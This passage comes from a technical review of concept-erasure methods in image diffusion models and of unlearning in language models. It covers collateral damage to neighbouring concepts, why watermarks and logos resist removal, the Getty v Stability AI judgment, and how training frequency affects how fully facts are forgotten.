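The experiments are informative even if the theorem needs correcting. Wang and colleagues tested each target with direct, indirect and neighbour prompts, plus prompts for three unrelated concepts, such as cactus or jellyfish. Neighbour preservation is the classifier's accuracy on neighbours after the edit, divided by its accuracy before. The table gives percentages for eight of the methods, averaged over the five targets.

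| Method | Target absent, direct prompts | Target present, indirect prompts | Neighbours preserved | Unrelated concepts preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-form editing (UCE) | 80.6 | 10.5 | 88.6 | 99.3 |
| SEOT | 82.6 | 24.5 | 85.1 | 98.7 |
| ESD | 80.7 | 20.9 | 80.6 | 97.0 |
| AdvUnlearn | 98.5 | 9.0 | 71.5 | 99.4 |
| SAFREE | 91.4 | 8.4 | 64.7 | 85.7 |
| SLD, strongest | 99.6 | 0.5 | 58.8 | 89.1 |
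| RECE | 99.4 | 3.0 | 56.1 | 93.5 |
| STEREO | 99.8 | 3.5 | 18.0 | 70.8 |

SEOT and SAFREE alter the text embedding during generation. AdvUnlearn and RECE search for inputs that bring the target back, then train or edit the model against them. STEREO does this too, but then suppresses the whole subspace those inputs span.

None of the 13 methods averaged both above 90 percent on erasing the target and above 80 percent on preserving neighbouring concepts. TRUST, which fine-tunes only the neurons most closely tied to the target, came closest, with 94.2 and 76.4 percent. Twelve of the methods preserved more than 85 percent of the unrelated concepts, so most of the damage was to neighbouring ones. This is the best evidence for the second view, because superposition alone would mostly affect unrelated concepts.

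Some individual removals were clean, which the averages don't show. SEOT erased castle from 98 percent of the pictures and preserved 98.2 percent of its neighbours, while AdvUnlearn erased it from 100 percent and preserved 83.1 percent. For dog, bear, horse and cat, none of the seven methods with published results for each target passed both thresholds.

STEREO's results follow $\kappa$ exactly. It preserved 32.0 percent of castle's neighbours, 27.6 percent of cat's, 14.7 percent of horse's, 13.8 percent of bear's and 1.8 percent of dog's. But even for castle it lost more than two thirds of the neighbours, while SEOT lost under 2 percent, so most of that loss comes from the method.

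ESD is an exception to this pattern, because it preserved 93.5 percent of dog's neighbours, its best result on the five targets, although dog has the highest $\kappa$. One reason may be that it removed the dog from only 75 percent of the pictures. Yet it moved the activations of dog's neighbours further than those of any other target's neighbours, by 235 units compared with 128 for castle. The theorem bounds how far activations move, but a large movement doesn't necessarily damage the pictures.

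### More targets and other models

Wang and colleagues later added snake, fish, tree, butterfly and car, with coefficients from 0.37 to 0.83, and tested four methods on them. Average neighbour preservation fell steadily as $\kappa$ rose, but only from 65.0 to 58.8 percent. The choice of method mattered much more. For car, preservation ranged from 16 percent with STEREO to 79 percent with the fine-tuning method EraseDiff. Erasure also varied in strength, with ESD removing the snake from 98 percent of the pictures and the tree from 40 percent.

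Averaged across the same four methods, preservation for the first five targets also follows a less regular pattern than with STEREO alone: 67.5 percent for castle, 63.5 for cat, 52.9 for horse, 45.6 for bear and 58.4 for dog. Preservation is still highest for castle, but it is higher for dog, the most entangled target, than for horse or bear.

The SDXL tests covered only ESD, on three targets. ESD preserved 90.9 percent of neighbours when the target was cat ($\kappa = 0.65$), 85.0 percent for castle (0.72) and 77.1 percent for dog (0.92). Preservation fell as $\kappa$ rose, as predicted, but there are only three data points. Castle's $\kappa$ was 0.27 on the older model, so a target that is easy to separate in one generator may not be in another.

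FLUX doesn't have the cross-attention layers that the estimate uses. A substitute measure gave values near 1 for everything, even for the overlap between airplanes and teapots, so it can't test the link with $\kappa$. ESD still damaged neighbours selectively on FLUX, preserving only 36 to 41 percent of them but at least 95 percent of unrelated concepts. Wang and colleagues measured no overlap in T5, FLUX's text encoder, for any of the five original targets, so the overlap apparently doesn't have to come from the text encoder.

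### A labrador is also a dog

Dog's five neighbours are puppy, labrador, husky, beagle and retriever. A model that can no longer draw dogs must fail on all five, so STEREO's 1.8 percent is roughly what we would expect if it had erased dogs completely. Likewise, mares, stallions and foals are horses, and all seven of snake's neighbours are snakes. Failing to draw donkeys and zebras after erasing horses, or palaces after erasing castles, is a clearer example of collateral damage.

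The theorem has the same problem. If generation is smooth, a prompt that never produces a horse must lie at least $1/L$, about 5.7 units, from every prompt that always does. At that distance, the proof no longer shows that the activation must move. The theorem therefore guarantees damage only to prompts whose pictures sometimes contain the target, which include prompts for mares but not prompts for an unmistakable donkey.

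Snake has a low $\kappa$ even though all its neighbours are snakes, so $\kappa$ isn't just a count of subtypes. But the added targets' neighbours are mostly subtypes, which may be why $\kappa$ makes so little difference among these targets.

*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) counts surviving subtypes as failed removals. Its benchmark, SEE, groups 79 everyday objects under 11 broad categories and combines each object with sizes, colours and materials, for 5,056 prompts. If the target is "vehicle", the model should no longer generate cars. By that rule, a surviving labrador would count against a method meant to erase dogs, whereas Wang and colleagues count it as preserved.

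Saha and colleagues tested six methods for removing concepts from Stable Diffusion and found that the removal of broad categories was very easy to evade. For eight of the 11 categories, prompts for members of the removed category still produced it in at least 78 percent of pictures with every method. Models still drew pizza after the removal of "food" and bicycles after the removal of "vehicle". Prompts for specific versions of a target also evaded removal. For example, a model that no longer drew "a bird" still drew "a red bird". Across all prompts that contained the target or one of its variants, the target's presence fell from 93 percent to between 23 and 34 percent.

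Removing the variants one at a time worked better than removing them all together. With some methods, the model still produced the object after an attempt to remove all 63 variants of "couch" or "teddy bear" at once.

SEE also shows damage to neighbouring concepts. Erasing "blue couch" left the models unable to draw a blue chair, and accuracy was lower for concepts closer to the target, as the second view predicts. But the damage extended beyond close neighbours. Accuracy across all the concepts that should have survived fell from 92 percent to between 53 and 67 percent. It fell to 67 percent with closed-form editing, although Wang and colleagues found that the same method left unrelated concepts almost intact. SEE's prompts often specify several attributes, as in "a small red wooden car", while Wang and colleagues tested only three unrelated concepts per target. Their results may therefore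 make the damage look more selective than it is.

Another side effect is attribute leakage, in which a property requested for the erased object appears on a different one. With "couch" as the target, the prompt might ask for a blue couch and a potted plant. The second object took on the attribute in 35 percent of pictures before erasure and in 52 to 61 percent afterwards. In one example, after "bench" was erased, a prompt for a wooden bench and a bird produced a wooden bird. The attention maps showed that "wooden" had shifted from the bench to the bird.

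Overlap remains a problem for methods that protect a retained subspace. *HOSE* (2026), which presents one such projection method, reports that the method only partly erased "cassette player" because the concept overlaps with other electronic devices in the cross-attention layers. When the target was "tench", however, accuracy fell on unrelated classes. *HOSE* also attributes this drop to entanglement, but damage to unrelated concepts fits superposition better.

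### A mark on 3 percent of the picture

Wang and colleagues estimated $\kappa$ for sunglasses and eyes to check whether their measure can detect small things. They got 0.99 and 0.97, but didn't erase either concept. The prompts named the object, so it may well have been the main subject of the picture. The neighbours were also near-synonyms, such as spectacles, or parts of the target, such as the iris of an eye, so high overlap would be unsurprising whatever the object's size.

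The averaging over positions is a more serious problem for a logo that the prompt doesn't mention, although no experiment has tested this. If a logo covers a fraction $f$ of the positions and changes the activation at each of them by $\delta$, the average changes by $f\delta$. With $f = 0.03$, which is about two positions in the 8 by 8 grid in the middle of the U-Net, the average changes by only 3 percent of $\delta$.

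If $\delta$ is as long as the average activation and perpendicular to it, the cosine distance between a laptop with the logo and the same laptop without it is about 0.0005. The estimate counts two samples as overlapping if their distance is below a cutoff. For the five original targets, the cutoff was between 0.13 and 0.18, roughly 300 times the distance between the two laptops. The estimate would therefore give branded laptops a $\kappa$ near 1, even if a simple test at each position could distinguish the logo from the bare lid every time. A high $\kappa$ would be weak evidence that the logo is hard to separate.

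The lower bound is very weak in this case. Between the two laptops, the probability of a logo drops from 1 to 0 while the average activation moves by $0.03\lVert\delta\rVert$, so $L$ must be at least $1/(0.03\lVert\delta\rVert)$. With $\kappa = 1$, the bound on $\gamma$ is then at most $0.03\lVert\delta\rVert(1-\varepsilon)$. Taking the logo off the lid moves the average activation at least that far, so an edit can satisfy the bound without changing the rest of the picture. The theorem doesn't cover painting over the logo in the finished picture, because that doesn't move any activations.

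The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that removing a small mark must damage the scene. But it also doesn't show that current methods can avoid the damage, since most of them don't act on individual positions.

### Products, shops and packaging

The second view offers a more useful explanation for logos, based on context. A model learns from pictures that show a brand's logo on its products, shopfronts and packaging, so a prompt for any of these can produce the logo, as happens with the implicit prompts in LU-500. Malarz and colleagues point out that Coca-Cola's branding appears on clothing and vehicles as well as drinks, so a removal method has to break several links between the logo and its contexts.

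Wang and colleagues measured this kind of leakage for whole objects, using indirect prompts built from words that often appear with the target in captions. These prompts produced a horse in 75.5 percent of the original model's pictures and a cat in 96 percent, but a castle in only 9.5 percent. After ESD erased each target, horses still appeared in 33.5 percent and cats in 38 percent.

This is partly because the text encoders in many image models treat a prompt somewhat like an unordered collection of words. "Jockey" and "saddle" together suggest a horse even if the prompt doesn't name one, so an edit tied to the word "horse" can miss such prompts. This leakage can be prevented, since the strongest setting of SLD reduced it to 0.5 percent on average, but that setting also reduced neighbour preservation by 41 percent.

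A logo is more closely tied to its context than a horse is. Pictures of a jockey without a horse are unusual but easy to describe, and the training data probably contains some. Pictures of a MacBook's lid without the Apple logo must be much rarer, so the related concept most at risk from removing the logo is probably the MacBook itself, even though a laptop and a logo have little in common in meaning or appearance.

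Li and colleagues rank company logos by how strongly they resist removal, and interpret the ranking as a measure of entanglement. The logos of Hyundai, China Aerospace Science & Industry, Panasonic, RTX and Tata Motors are the hardest to remove. The ranking comes from ProLU, their prompt-rewriting baseline, so it measures how similar the mark looks once the prompt no longer hints at the brand. A high score could mean the mark is strongly linked to the remaining context, but a plain mark that resembles many others would also score high.

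Experiments on combinations of concepts more closely resemble the problem of removing a logo while keeping its product. In *Erasing Concept Combinations from Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*, Nie, Yao and colleagues (2025) tried to stop models from drawing combinations such as children drinking wine, while keeping their ability to draw children and wine separately. During fine-tuning, the model's ability to draw the combination declined along with its ability to draw the parts, with a correlation of at least 0.82 for every method they measured.

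They also erased 100 pairs of an object and a painting style, such as a cat in sketch style, and continued until a classifier recognised neither part in pictures of the pair. This did considerably more damage to pictures that shared the pair's object than to pictures that shared neither part. Before erasure, the classifier recognised objects in 98.8 percent of the pictures. After ESD, it recognised the pair's object in 47.5 percent of pictures in other styles, compared with 80.2 percent for pictures that shared neither the object nor the style. With Forget-Me-Not, the figures were 69.4 and 90.1 percent.

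Their own method, CoGFD, avoided most of this damage. With the erased pair's object in other styles, accuracy was 93.7 percent, almost the same as the 94.6 percent for pictures with nothing in common. For a combination $m$ with parts $c_1, \dots, c_k$, it minimises

$$\alpha\, e^{-D(m)} + (1-\alpha)\, e^{\sum_i D(c_i)}$$

where $D$ measures how far the edited model's noise predictions differ from the original's and $\alpha$ balances the two terms. The first term pushes the predictions for the combination away from the original, and the second holds those for the parts in place. The damage to the parts is therefore not a fixed consequence of learning them together.

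CoGFD worked best when training covered only the early, noisy steps, in which the main structures of a picture form. Training on the last quarter of the steps barely weakened the combination. Nie and colleagues didn't test logos, which are fine details and may take shape later than a child or a glass of wine.

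## Third view: the removal methods cannot find the mark

CoGFD could separate children from wine because its training had one term for the combination and another for its parts. Most removal methods are given only a word or a short prompt. According to the third view, this makes small features hard to remove, because the methods either act on the whole picture or use a word that the model doesn't connect with the mark. The marks in this section are small in area, but the most important example, the stock-photo watermark, is common in training data.

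### One percent of the picture

A 1024 × 1024 pixel image, compressed eightfold on each side, has a latent with 128 × 128, or 16,384, positions. A 100 × 100 pixel logo covers about 156 of them, just under 1 percent. If the network's squared error is the same everywhere, the logo accounts for that same share of the loss, and training mostly fits the background.

The error need not be the same everywhere. If the mark covers a share $f$ of the positions and the squared error there is $r$ times as large as elsewhere, its share of the loss is

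$$\frac{fr}{1 - f + fr}$$

For this logo, the share is 9 percent when $r = 10$ and 49 percent when $r = 100$. The background therefore dominates unless the error at the logo is about a hundred times larger than the error elsewhere.

That ratio would be extreme in ordinary training, but it is possible in removal. At the start of ESD training, the difference between the model's prediction and its target is $(1+\eta)$ times the change that the concept's name makes to the prediction. If the name changes the prediction only at the logo, the whole loss comes from the logo, however small it is. ESD also trains on pictures that the model generates from the concept's name. A picture for "Apple logo" probably shows a large logo, so the 1 percent that a logo covers on a laptop lid is a poor estimate of its share of the training.

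Repetition can also help a model learn a watermark that covers only a tiny part of each picture. Suppose the watermark supplies 1 percent of each picture's effect on the weights, always in the same direction, while the other 99 percent points in an unrelated direction for each picture. Over $N$ pictures, the watermark's effect grows in proportion to $N$ and the rest only in proportion to $\sqrt{N}$, so the two are equal after about 10,000 pictures. Real backgrounds have more in common than this, so the calculation is only an illustration.

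The area argument applies differently to guidance, which doesn't sum over positions. Each position gets its own correction, so a logo's small size doesn't weaken the correction there. Area instead affects how much of the change falls on the rest of the image. If a negative prompt changes the prediction five times as strongly at the logo as elsewhere, 81 percent of the total squared change still falls on the background. This fits LU-500, where the negative prompt altered the scene more than a thresholded method that removed slightly more of the logo. The area argument therefore explains collateral damage better than it explains why a mark survives.

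### A word that does not lead to the mark

The main evidence on surviving marks comes from Liu and colleagues, who found the unrequested watermarks in Stable Diffusion's pictures. They tested whether adding "watermark" to a prompt makes a watermark more likely. Over 1,000 samples, the correlation between the word and the mark was −0.08, with a reported p-value of 0.21. These figures are inconsistent, since a correlation of that size in 1,000 independent samples would have a p-value of about 0.01. Either way, adding the word clearly didn't make a watermark more likely. If half the prompts contained the word and 11 percent of the pictures had a watermark, a correlation of −0.08 would mean that watermarks were about 5 percentage points less common when the prompt contained the word.

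They also used cross-attention to check which parts of a picture were linked to the word "watermark". In their example, neither the original model nor Forget-Me-Not attended to the watermark, and negative prompts and SLD gave much the same pattern as the original. This is weaker evidence than the correlation, because it comes from one layer and other layers may behave differently.

A short derivation shows why a missing link would defeat so many methods at once. In a well-trained diffusion model, the change that a prompt $c$ makes to the noise prediction is

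$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t) = -\sigma_t\,\nabla_{z_t} \log p(c \mid z_t)$$

where $\sigma_t$ is the noise level and $p(c \mid z_t)$ is the probability that the noisy picture $z_t$ has the caption $c$. If pictures with a watermark are no more likely than others to have "watermark" in their captions, then adding or removing the mark doesn't change this probability. The difference on the left then contains nothing that would take the mark away. Negative prompts, SLD and ESD all subtract some multiple of that difference, so none of them would remove the mark, no matter how strongly it is applied. The mark's size doesn't enter into this at all.

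### Watermarks compared with unsafe images

Liu and colleagues ran the same removal methods on watermarks and on unsafe content such as violence and nudity. For the unsafe content, they used prompts from I2P, a benchmark of prompts that tend to produce it.

| Method | Pictures with a watermark | Unsafe pictures |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 11.1% | 39% |
| ESD | 11.3% | 19% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 10.8% | not tested |
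| Negative prompt | 11.1% | 16% |
| SLD, strong setting | 9.9% | 13% |
| Geom-Erasing | 7.3% | 9% |

ESD, negative prompts and SLD removed at least half of the unsafe pictures but almost none of the watermarks. The model has probably learned what words like "violence" and "nudity" look like, but not what "watermark" looks like. Liu and colleagues class both targets as implicit concepts, meaning that they appear without being named in the prompt. That can't be the only reason the methods fail on watermarks, because they would then have failed on unsafe pictures too.

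The comparison doesn't rule out size as an explanation, though, because a naked body or a violent scene usually fills much more of a picture than a watermark does.

### How Geom-Erasing works

Geom-Erasing, the method that Liu and colleagues propose, gives the model a new set of words for the mark and its position:

1. A detector finds the pictures that contain the mark, and where it is. For watermarks this is a ready-made classifier, and the parts of the picture that activate it most serve as the location.
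2. If the detector is confident enough, the method adds the mark's name to the picture's caption.
3. The method divides the picture into a grid, usually 32 by 32 cells, and gives every cell its own new token. It then adds the tokens of the cells that the mark covers to the caption.
4. Training continues on these longer captions with the usual loss, except that the marked cells have a different weight from the rest.
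5. When someone generates a picture, the mark's name and location tokens go into the negative prompt. The position of a future watermark is unknown, so the method picks location tokens evenly or at random from the whole grid.

The fourth step trains different things for different tasks. To clean the original Stable Diffusion, Liu and colleagues collected 5,000 prompts that produced watermarks and trained only the vectors of the new tokens. The model's weights stayed the same, so it can still draw watermarks, and anyone who leaves out the negative prompt will presumably get them. But the result is good evidence for the third view, because the network already contained enough information to avoid some of its watermarks when given an input that led to them.

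The fall from 11.1 to 7.3 percent may understate how well Geom-Erasing worked, because the detector may count some clean pictures as watermarked. The measured rate went as low as 5.0 percent in another experiment, so false alarms probably account for no more than 5 percentage points of either figure. Depending on the number of false alarms, Geom-Erasing removed between about a third and three fifths of the real watermarks.

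Removing a feature doesn't always require knowing its location. Liu and colleagues had locations for unsafe content only in sexual images. In the other six categories, their method learned only that the content was present, but it still had a lower rate of unsafe content than SLD in all six. The gap was widest for self-harm, at 6 percent compared with 19 percent for SLD.

### Which part of the method does the work

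Liu and colleagues tested the parts separately in a second task, where a user fine-tunes Stable Diffusion on new pictures, half of which have watermarks. The table also gives the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how much the generated pictures, as a group, differ from a set of real pictures, which here had no watermarks. A lower FID is better.

| Change to the fine-tuning | Pictures with a watermark | FID |
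|---|---|---|
| None | 30.4% | 7.59 |
| Re-weighted loss only | 29.4% | 6.46 |
| Name in the caption | 17.0% | 7.06 |
| Location in the caption | 11.2% | 6.97 |
| Name and location | 7.4% | 6.81 |
| Name, location and re-weighted loss | 7.2% | 6.42 |
| No change, but only watermark-free pictures | 7.1% | 6.93 |

With name and location in the captions, the model produced about as few watermarks as one fine-tuned on clean pictures. None of these results used a negative prompt. Adding one with location tokens lowered the watermark rate from 7.2 to 5.0 percent but worsened FID from 6.42 to about 7. Most of the improvement therefore came from better captions during training, so this method prevents a mark from being learned more than it removes one afterwards.

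The re-weighted loss is the closest thing here to a direct test of the area argument, because it changes how much the marked region counts. With $T$ cells in the grid and $K$ of them marked, the printed formula gives each marked cell the weight

$$w = \frac{T}{K + \alpha(T-K)}$$

and every other cell $\alpha w$. For $T = 1{,}024$, $K = 72$ and $\alpha = 0.25$, that is 3.3 for marked cells and 0.83 for the rest. This contradicts the text of the paper, which describes the marked cells as having the smaller weight, so either the formula or the description has the two the wrong way round. In both cases the relative weight changes by a factor of four, and the watermark rate moved by only one point. If the mark's share of the loss decided whether the model learned it, the effect should have been larger.

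It is less clear why location helps so much. Liu and colleagues credit the geometric information, and the method does get worse when they shift the locations far enough, but it works until the shifted and true areas overlap by only about 40 percent of their combined area. The method also adds dozens of new location tokens to the caption of every marked picture, which is a much stronger signal that a mark is present than the single word "watermark". Fine-tuning with the same number of new tokens in a fixed order, carrying no location, would separate the two explanations.

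The results also vary unevenly with the settings. On the 32 by 32 grid, increasing the number of location tokens from 64 to 72 cut the watermark rate from 12.6 to 7.4 percent, but a further increase to 80 changed nothing. With a coarse 8 by 8 grid and four location tokens, the rate was 18.3 percent, slightly worse than with the name alone. Only the best settings gave a rate of about 7 percent, and some of the differences may be chance variation between training runs.

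### Size or missing labels

When captions don't mention a mark, the model can only learn how often it accompanies each kind of caption. If a share $q(c)$ of the pictures with caption $c$ have the mark, then a perfectly trained model generates pictures from the mixture

$$p(x \mid c) = q(c)\,p(x \mid c, \text{mark}) + (1 - q(c))\,p(x \mid c, \text{no mark})$$

and puts the mark in a share $q(c)$ of them. Captions that name the mark split the mixture, so that an ordinary caption goes only with clean pictures.

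Missing labels matter a great deal for watermarks. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned on captions that never mentioned watermarks, the watermark rate in generated pictures rose steadily during training, and it ended higher when more of the training pictures were marked. The ablation kept the pictures and the size of the marks the same, and changing the captions alone cut the rate from 30.4 to 7.4 percent.

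Two other marks allow a rough comparison by size. Liu and colleagues pasted QR codes onto cartoon pictures and used a third set of pictures that all contained text. The table shows how many generated pictures had the mark after fine-tuning on each set.

| Mark | Training pictures with the mark | No removal | ESD | Forget-Me-Not | Negative prompt | SLD | Geom-Erasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
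| QR code | 25% | 75% | 18% | 80% | 60% | 70% | 5% |
| Watermark | 50% | 30% | 29% | 31% | 28% | 33% | 5% |
| Text | 100% | 72% | 38% | 75% | 66% | 66% | 13% |

The QR codes were between a quarter and half as wide as the picture, so they covered roughly 6 to 25 percent of it, far more than a typical logo. Negative prompts and SLD still left most of them in place, so a large mark can evidently be hard to remove too. ESD did much better on QR codes than on watermarks. This could be because of their size, but Liu and colleagues have another explanation. ESD moves the model away from whatever it generates for the target's name, and the fine-tuned model put QR codes in most of its pictures anyway. ESD would then remove the codes, along with other things, without having identified them. FID did rise from 66 to 91, a large loss of quality.

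The QR codes also show the limits of the mixture formula. Only a quarter of the training pictures had a code, but three quarters of the generated ones did. The training set had only a few hundred pictures, and the formula assumes that the model has learned the proportions correctly. For QR codes and text, the same detector also located the marks for Geom-Erasing and counted those that survived, which may make the method look more effective than it is.

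A cleaner experiment would paste one mark onto the same pictures at several sizes, with and without its name in the captions, and run the same removal methods on every version. If labels are what matters, the methods should fail on a large unnamed mark and succeed on a small named one.

Logos already provide something like the second case. Stable Diffusion 3 draws company logos on request, so it connects the names with the marks. Missing labels therefore can't explain why the guidance methods in LU-500 left the logos recognisable or changed the scene. But *Obliviate* removed nearly all Coca-Cola logos from three other generators by using the logo's name, and did far worse on one of them when it used a description of the logo's appearance. Methods that work through words therefore seem to need a link between word and mark, but that link isn't enough for all of them.

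### Getty's watermark in court

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, watermarks the previews on its websites with a grey banner showing its name. It sued Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, partly because the model generated pictures with distorted copies of that banner. The High Court of Justice's judgment in *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025) includes a good deal of technical evidence on how this happens.

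The experts for both sides agreed that the watermark had probably appeared on many different pictures in the training data, with many different captions. If the model had been trained repeatedly on one watermarked picture, it would have memorised the whole picture. They added that this variety makes it hard to say which prompt will produce the watermark.

Some words do make the models produce the mark, however. Getty's team got its watermark from versions 1.2 to 2.1 with prompts containing "news photo", and the mark of its sister site iStock from versions 1.2 to 1.4 with "vector art". In the mixture formula, $q(c)$ is high for those captions because many such pictures came from Getty's websites. The mark is linked to these words rather than to its own name, so erasing "news photo" might remove more watermarks than erasing "watermark", but it would also damage news photos, which is the problem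 the second view describes.

Users reported mixed results with negative prompts. One Reddit user wrote that putting "watermark" or "text" in the negative prompt usually removed the stamp. Another asked version 2.1 for a Japanese temple garden, found something like Getty's stamp in half the pictures, and still saw a ghostly version after using "text" as a negative prompt. These are anecdotes, but the first suggests that negative prompts don't always fail as they did in Liu and colleagues' test.

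Cleaning the training data seems to have worked better. From version 1.2 onwards, the developers filtered out pictures that a classifier rated as more likely than not to have a watermark, but the marks still appeared. Stability tried again to remove watermarks from the data before releasing SDXL. Getty's team then made 2,600 attempts to produce its watermark with SDXL and version 1.6, using prompts designed for the purpose, and none succeeded. Separate experiments for another part of the case produced one watermark from SDXL and three from version 1.6. The models also differed in other ways, so this isn't a controlled test of filtering.

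None of these experiments measures how often ordinary users would see the mark. Stability ran 1,000 prompts from real users through four versions of the model and found no Getty or iStock watermarks. That result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3 percent of prompts. The experts also thought the sample was probably biased towards artists, whose prompts are less likely to trigger the mark. Liu and colleagues' figure of 11 percent includes watermarks of every kind, and their prompts came from captions of web pictures.

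A low rate was not enough to protect Stability from the legal claim, because Getty only had to show that each version had produced at least one of its marks in the UK. Stability didn't argue that the number of marks was too small to matter. The judge inferred that at least one British user of versions 1.2, 1.3, 1.4 and 2.1 had generated a Getty watermark with the words "news photo". A removal method that cut the rate by a third would probably not have changed that finding.

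The court then found trade mark infringement, but only in specific and quite limited instances from early versions, as the law firm CMS reports in *Getty Images v Stability AI*. In December 2025 the judge refused Stability permission to appeal this finding and allowed Getty to appeal on secondary copyright infringement, according to Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings*. Getty's appeal was due before the Court of Appeal in 2026, as the law firm Pinsent Masons notes in *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. The appeal concerns copyright, not the generated watermarks.

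## Fourth view: rare and small features are easier to remove

Repetition in the training data may make stock-photo watermarks hard to remove, whatever their size. The fourth view, which follows from this idea, is that rare features should be easy to remove because the model has learned them only weakly and little else depends on them. The best evidence comes from language models, where researchers can count how often a fact occurs in the training text, so "small" mostly means rare in this section. There is less evidence on features that are small in meaning, length or area.

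### Biographies repeated ten times

In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) trained four GPT-2 models of 20 million to 210 million parameters from scratch on biographies of 10,000 invented people. Each biography gave a birthday, a university, an employer and a few similar details. The biographies of one sixth of the people, the high-count group, appeared ten times as often as the others. The training data also contained questions and answers about half of the people. The models learned from these to answer about 80 percent of the questions about the other half correctly, with little difference between the high-count and low-count groups.

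The researchers then tried to remove one detail at a time, such as the employer. They mainly used gradient ascent, which changes the weights to increase the error on the target answers. A second term in the loss protected the answers about other people. They applied this training only to questions, then tested the models both by asking the questions and by having the models complete the biographies.

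In the 20-million-parameter model, accuracy on questions about employers fell well below 20 percent for both groups. But the model could still fill in many employers when completing biographies, and it scored about 20 points higher on this for the high-count group. More also remained for the high-count group in the larger models and with SimNPO, a method that lowers the probability of unwanted answers more cautiously. Larger models lost more accuracy on the questions but less on the biographies.

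This is strong evidence on frequency because invented people have no fame and no web of related facts, and the models had learned both groups about equally well before the removal. However, the extra copies of a biography used newly drawn wordings, so the high-count group had more variety as well as more repetition. The low-count group also wasn't very rare. Training made 100 passes over the data, so the models were trained on each low-count biography roughly 100 times and each high-count one roughly 1,000 times.

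Refusal training, which teaches the model to answer "I don't know", was the exception. Biography completion stayed above 98 percent in both groups. There was no gap because the models had forgotten nothing. Krishnan and colleagues point out that the phrase never appeared in the original training data, and think the models memorised it as the response to these questions.

### Why repetition would protect a fact

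A simple calculation gives one reason for the frequency effect. Let $p$ be the probability of the right answer and $m = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$ its log-odds. The training loss is $-\log p$, and a small step of size $\eta$ down its slope raises $m$ by $\eta(1-p)$. The steps shrink as the model becomes more certain. Starting from even odds, and counting in units of $1/\eta$, the number of steps needed to reach $p$ is

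$$\frac{p}{1-p} + \log\frac{p}{1-p} - 1$$

Gradient ascent reverses the training steps, so a fact that took ten times as much training also takes ten times as much unlearning. Training a replacement answer instead minimizes $-\log(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the old answer. The slope of this loss is steepest when the model is certain of the old answer.

| Probability of the right answer | Steps to learn it | Steps back to even odds, gradient ascent | Steps back to even odds, replacement answer |
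|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| 99% | 103 | 103 | 6 |
| 99.9% | 1,005 | 1,005 | 8 |

The facts in the second and third rows would look almost the same on an accuracy test, yet one takes ten times as long to unlearn as the other. This could be why the two groups of biographies looked alike before unlearning and differed afterwards. The calculation leaves out a good deal, including that real facts share weights and that common training algorithms rescale small steps. It also covers only the question being trained, so the last column doesn't show that a replacement answer removes the fact elsewhere in the model.

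### Capitals, books and authors

Krishnan and colleagues repeated the test on OLMo-7B, an open model whose training text is public. They used three sets of real facts: country capitals, book authors, and a mixture from the zsRE benchmark. For each fact, they counted how often its two names occurred within 200 tokens of each other in the training text. They then unlearned either 100 frequent facts or 100 rare ones. The typical frequent fact occurred at least 100 times as often as the typical rare one.

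In every experiment, the model forgot the rare facts more fully than the frequent ones for the same loss of general ability. When the researchers reworded the question, it often still gave the right answer for frequent facts. In other cases it stopped giving the answer, but a second test showed that the fact was still there. This test presented the question with its answer and compared the probabilities of "True" and "False". For frequent facts, the score on this test never fell below 99 percent of its starting value, even when the model no longer produced the answer.

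Tests based on probabilities are generally less sensitive to unlearning. Scores on two multiple-choice benchmarks hardly changed, even in runs where the model became much worse at answering ordinary questions. The 99 percent figure may therefore partly reflect the type of test, but the same test did show a loss for rare facts.

Real facts also differ in more than frequency. The capital of France is connected to far more of the other facts in a model than the capital of a small island state is, so under the second view it should also be harder to remove. The invented biographies don't have this problem, so they are better evidence that frequency itself matters.

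However, tests on invented facts may make removal look too easy. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) compared real faces with synthetic identities, and real landmarks with fictitious ones, in two models that take images and text. The models had learned the real items in their original training and the invented ones in a short round of fine-tuning afterward. Under identical unlearning settings, they lost the recently added knowledge much faster. Many benchmarks use invented facts added this way, so their results probably overstate how well a method would remove something the model learned from the web.

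Faster removal doesn't guarantee less collateral damage. Yamashita, Yamanaka and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets*, used gradient ascent to remove knowledge of real people and of fictional people they had added by fine-tuning. After complete removal, Mistral-7B retained 12 percent of the tested facts about other real people and 68 percent of those about other fictional people, but Llama 3.1 8B retained 21 percent for real people and 4 percent for fictional ones.

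### A forgotten name with its facts intact

A model that stops naming a rare person may still hold facts about them. In *ShadowBench*, Maharjan and Liu (2026) tested this with questions that never give the name. Each question describes someone only as "the subject" and asks which of several other facts belongs to the same person. They first unlearned Elon Musk, and kept only questions that the original model had answered correctly. After unlearning with NPO, the reasoning model Qwen3-8B did much worse on questions that named Musk. It still answered 65 percent of the anonymous questions correctly, and wrote Musk's name in its reasoning for 92 percent of them.

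They then applied NPO to well-known and obscure people and companies, ranked mainly by Wikipedia traffic and article length. The model named the well-known targets in its reasoning at least 74 percent of the time and never named the obscure ones. This fits the fourth view, but accuracy on the anonymous questions about obscure targets was still between 60 and 90 percent, so unlearning had removed the name but left many of the links between the facts.

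The result for obscure targets should be read with some caution, because the model may seldom have written their names even before unlearning, and in a multiple-choice test it can sometimes pick a plausible fact without knowing whom it describes. But a test that searches the output for the name would show complete success, as it would for the model that was told to avoid a brand and dropped the name but kept describing the red label.

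### What kind of content resists

Yamashita and colleagues also found that a person's name was easier to remove than the facts attached to it, and they tested whether the type of word could explain this. They made a single gradient-ascent update and measured how much the loss rose on words that state a fact about the person. It rose more for proper nouns than for common nouns, by 0.037 versus 0.016 on Mistral-7B and by 0.0093 versus 0.0040 on Llama 3.1 8B. Proper nouns are narrower in meaning, so this could count as evidence that narrow features are easier to remove.

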